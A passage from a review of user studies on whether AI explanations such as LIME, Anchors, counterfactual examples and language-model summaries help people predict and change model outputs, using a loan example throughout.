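|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME's on the census data and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error range from 8 to 13 points, so the study can't rule out moderate benefits from the other methods. It does not confirm the advantage of Anchors over LIME, but it is too imprecise to refute it.

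Hase and Bansal also showed the students the intercept and the sum of the weights, which LIME's standard display does not include. LIME's gain on the census data may therefore depend on numbers that most users never see.

A rule may not help with a counterfactual question if the change to the input means the rule no longer applies. In one example, the model rated a film review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The students had to predict the output after several words changed, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". The rule therefore gave them no information about the new output. None of the explanations improved accuracy on this question.

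The forward test also depends on memory, since the students could not look back at the explained examples while making predictions. A person who can look at the lender's equation while predicting might do better than the students did.

### Do people do the arithmetic?

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) observed how people use equations and rules. They trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six features, and explained the networks with either the weights of a linear equation or a small decision tree. These explanations described the whole model rather than its behavior around one input, but the user's task was similar to the refused applicant's.

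In a first study, 24 students thought aloud while they worked. Some multiplied each weight by the feature's value and estimated the total. Others ignored the size of the weights and judged by their signs and by whether the values looked high or low. When the total was close to the threshold, one student who tried to calculate it said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me."

The students also had to change the model's output by changing one feature. One student worked out that the total had to fall by 290 and that each unit of height contributed 90, so height had to fall by a little over three units. The refused applicant solves the equation for an income of 24,000 in the same way. Other students repeated a change they had used before, whether or not it suited the new input.

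In the main study, 340 online participants did both tasks. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results describe people who understood the display. The equation and the tree each agreed with the neural network on 90% of the test inputs, so anyone who always applied one of them correctly would have scored 90% in the forward test.

Participants scored well below 90%. On the mushroom data, they were right 65.6% of the time with the weights and 78.7% with the tree. On the wine data, people with the tree scored 74.8%. The shortfall is the difference between what an explanation makes possible and what people achieve with it. Guo and colleagues also separate the two in their framework.

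Hiding the tree lowered accuracy to 63.9% on both datasets, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to remember than rules. Participants may also have made little use of the weights even when they could see them, because they learned the model's output after every forward prediction. Every group saw an explanation at some point, so the study can't separate these possibilities.

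Participants may have been sensible to avoid the arithmetic. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a simulation of human reasoning to the participants' answers. For wine, where the numbers are large, rough calculation was right in 48% of the simulated cases and judging by eye in 73%. For mushrooms, where the numbers are smaller, rough calculation was right in 63% and judging by eye in 53%. A lender that wants applicants to use its equation could therefore help them by choosing convenient units or providing a calculator.

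Participants had difficulty finding a successful change with either explanation. On the wine data, they changed the neural network's output in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with rules. On the mushroom data, the explanations did not differ significantly. In the simulations, changes that went further past the explanation's calculated threshold succeeded more often, because that threshold often differed from the model's. The refused applicant has the same reason to aim for 13 points when the lender requires 12.

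### What people learn from counterfactual examples

Other experiments test whether people can learn how a model works from counterfactual examples. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used an online game in which players chose plants to feed a group of aliens. The group grew or shrank depending on how good the mixture of plants was. After every two rounds, players saw what they could have chosen to get a better result.

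Kuhl and colleagues gave one group of players the closest counterfactual examples and the other group examples from the training data, which researchers often consider more plausible. They recruited 100 players and analysed data from the 74 who passed their attention and effort checks. In the last two of the 12 rounds, players with the closest examples had significantly more aliens, although the researchers had expected the plausible examples to help more.

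But these players were no better at identifying which plants mattered. Both groups classified about three of the five plants correctly. They had learned to choose better inputs without being able to explain the rule. That may be enough for someone who only wants to get a loan. The result also comes from an invented world where nobody could know what was plausible. A loan applicant might well prefer an example that resembles a real customer.

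Every group in the study received explanations, but Kuhl and colleagues report that, in a separate experiment with the same game, the closest examples improved performance compared with no explanation.

A single example leaves people unsure what the model will do with any input that doesn't match it. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared single examples with regions, which give a range of values for each feature.

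In one study, 252 online participants imagined that a random forest had rejected their loan applications. Each participant saw either examples or regions, presented as numbers, text or pictures, and answered 12 questions about how to obtain a loan. People who saw regions gave significantly more correct answers, felt that they understood the system better and were more confident. The format affected how long participants took, but not how well they understood.

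This is the best evidence so far that stating where a counterfactual holds, as explanation cards do, would help ordinary applicants. But a region contains more information than an example, so it should help with any question that the example can't settle. The experiment shows that people can use the extra information, but every participant saw an explanation, so we can't tell from it how much either format improves on no explanation.

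VanNostrand and colleagues review earlier studies with similar results. Bove and colleagues found that people understood a loan model better with several counterfactual examples than with one. For a model that predicts reoffending, Wang and colleagues found that counterfactual examples and feature importance improved understanding by about the same amount.

### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

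Researchers usually assume that an explanation with higher fidelity helps people more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 online participants. They showed each participant wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A curve belonged to class A if it contained a particular peak and to class B if it contained a particular valley. Random bumps of similar size made the peak or valley hard to find.

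For one group, coloured highlighting covered exactly the part of the curve that had determined the class. For the others, it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that part. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the right part | Average accuracy | Participants who described the correct pattern |
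|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The declines at 70% and 55% are clear, but it is unclear from the study whether 85% is worse than 100%. A small gain in fidelity may therefore make little difference to people, particularly if the explanation is already poor. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With perfect highlighting, some participants scored highly while others remained close to guessing.

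Baer and colleagues didn't use a real model or include a group without highlighting. But only the position of the highlighting differed, so nothing else about the explanations can account for the results. The study shows the effect of correctness but not of verifiability, because the highlighting alone didn't tell participants how to determine a curve's class.

### Confidence and accuracy

People's opinions of an explanation don't reliably show whether it helps them. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. The combination of all four explanations was among the highest rated, but it produced no clear improvement. Players in the alien game rated the two kinds of example about equally, although one group had learned more.

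VanNostrand and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who felt more confident did give more correct answers, possibly because their method guarantees valid counterfactuals. Similarly, Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. A person can fully understand a wrong explanation, feel confident and still make the wrong prediction.

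Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which feature importance helped people predict a model's behaviour but made them worse at noticing its mistakes. For example, a loan officer who can predict a model's score may be less likely to question whether it is reasonable.

### Language models in place of people

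User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as test subjects. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written summaries make SHAP values more useful. The model being explained predicted a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values for 60 weeks into short texts, and the same two language models then acted as the readers in place of people.

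In the counterfactual test, the researchers altered the three features with the largest SHAP values, and readers said whether the prediction would rise, fall or stay within 5%. They were right 53.3% of the time with the SHAP values alone and 57.9% when they also had the text, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Neither score is much better than the 46.7% they would have got by always answering "rise". Every reader saw the SHAP values, so the test can't show whether they helped.

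The study also includes a task that Lukassen and colleagues call forward simulation. Unlike in the usual test, the readers already knew the model's output and had to estimate how far it was from the real electricity use. The text didn't improve their accuracy. Readers were almost as accurate with a text about the wrong week (45.8%) as with the correct one (47.9%), and they reported similar confidence with both.

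In one test, the texts made readers worse at spotting unreliable predictions. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's past consumption with values that were wrong for the season, and asked the readers whether the resulting prediction was reliable. The readers recognised 30% of these predictions as unreliable without a text, but only 15% with one. The text described the SHAP values correctly but made an absurd input sound normal. People might react the same way, but this experiment can't establish that.

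Researchers also apply counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models give of their own answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then repeats the prediction after reading an explanation of the original answer, and the difference in accuracy measures the explanation's effect. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar comparison with both human participants and language models.

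The comparison is essential because language models can bypass the explanation when they simulate another model, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns. A strong predictor might work out the answer to the changed question without the explanation, and its high accuracy would then be no evidence of the explanation's quality.

The result can also depend on which language model makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour with five predictors of different strength. The original models' explanations didn't improve predictions compared with the transcript alone. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A score from one language model therefore doesn't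 show how much an explanation would help another model, let alone a person.

### Separating the properties from the methods

None of these experiments tests verifiability or counterfactuality separately from the method that provides it. LIME, Anchors and the prototype method differ in length, format and accuracy as well as in what they let a user calculate. In Hase and Bansal's study, the prototype group also had to predict a different model from the other groups. VanNostrand and colleagues came closest to isolating counterfactuality by varying how far the counterfactual information extended, but all their participants received some of this information.

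*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), a preliminary study, suggests that the two properties can have opposite effects. It compared a transparent description of the model, Shapley values and counterfactual examples. Counterfactual examples helped people act on a decision, but people who saw them may have been worse at predicting other decisions than people who saw no explanation. One proposed reason is that the examples drew attention to the features a person could change and away from the rest. People also believed that Shapley values would help them change an outcome, but their test results did not support this. The explanations differed in many other ways, so the results don't show that either property alone caused these effects.

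The loan example suggests a cleaner experiment. One group would receive the full equation, 5i + 2y − 6, with its limits, and another would receive only the rates of 5 and 2 with the same limits. Only the first group could calculate a score, so a difference in forward simulation would measure the value of verifiability. A third group would receive the full equation and the advice that an income of 24,000 is enough. Comparing the first and third groups at finding a successful change would show whether people need to be given the change or can work it out themselves. A fourth group would receive no explanation, to show whether any of the explanations were better than guessing.
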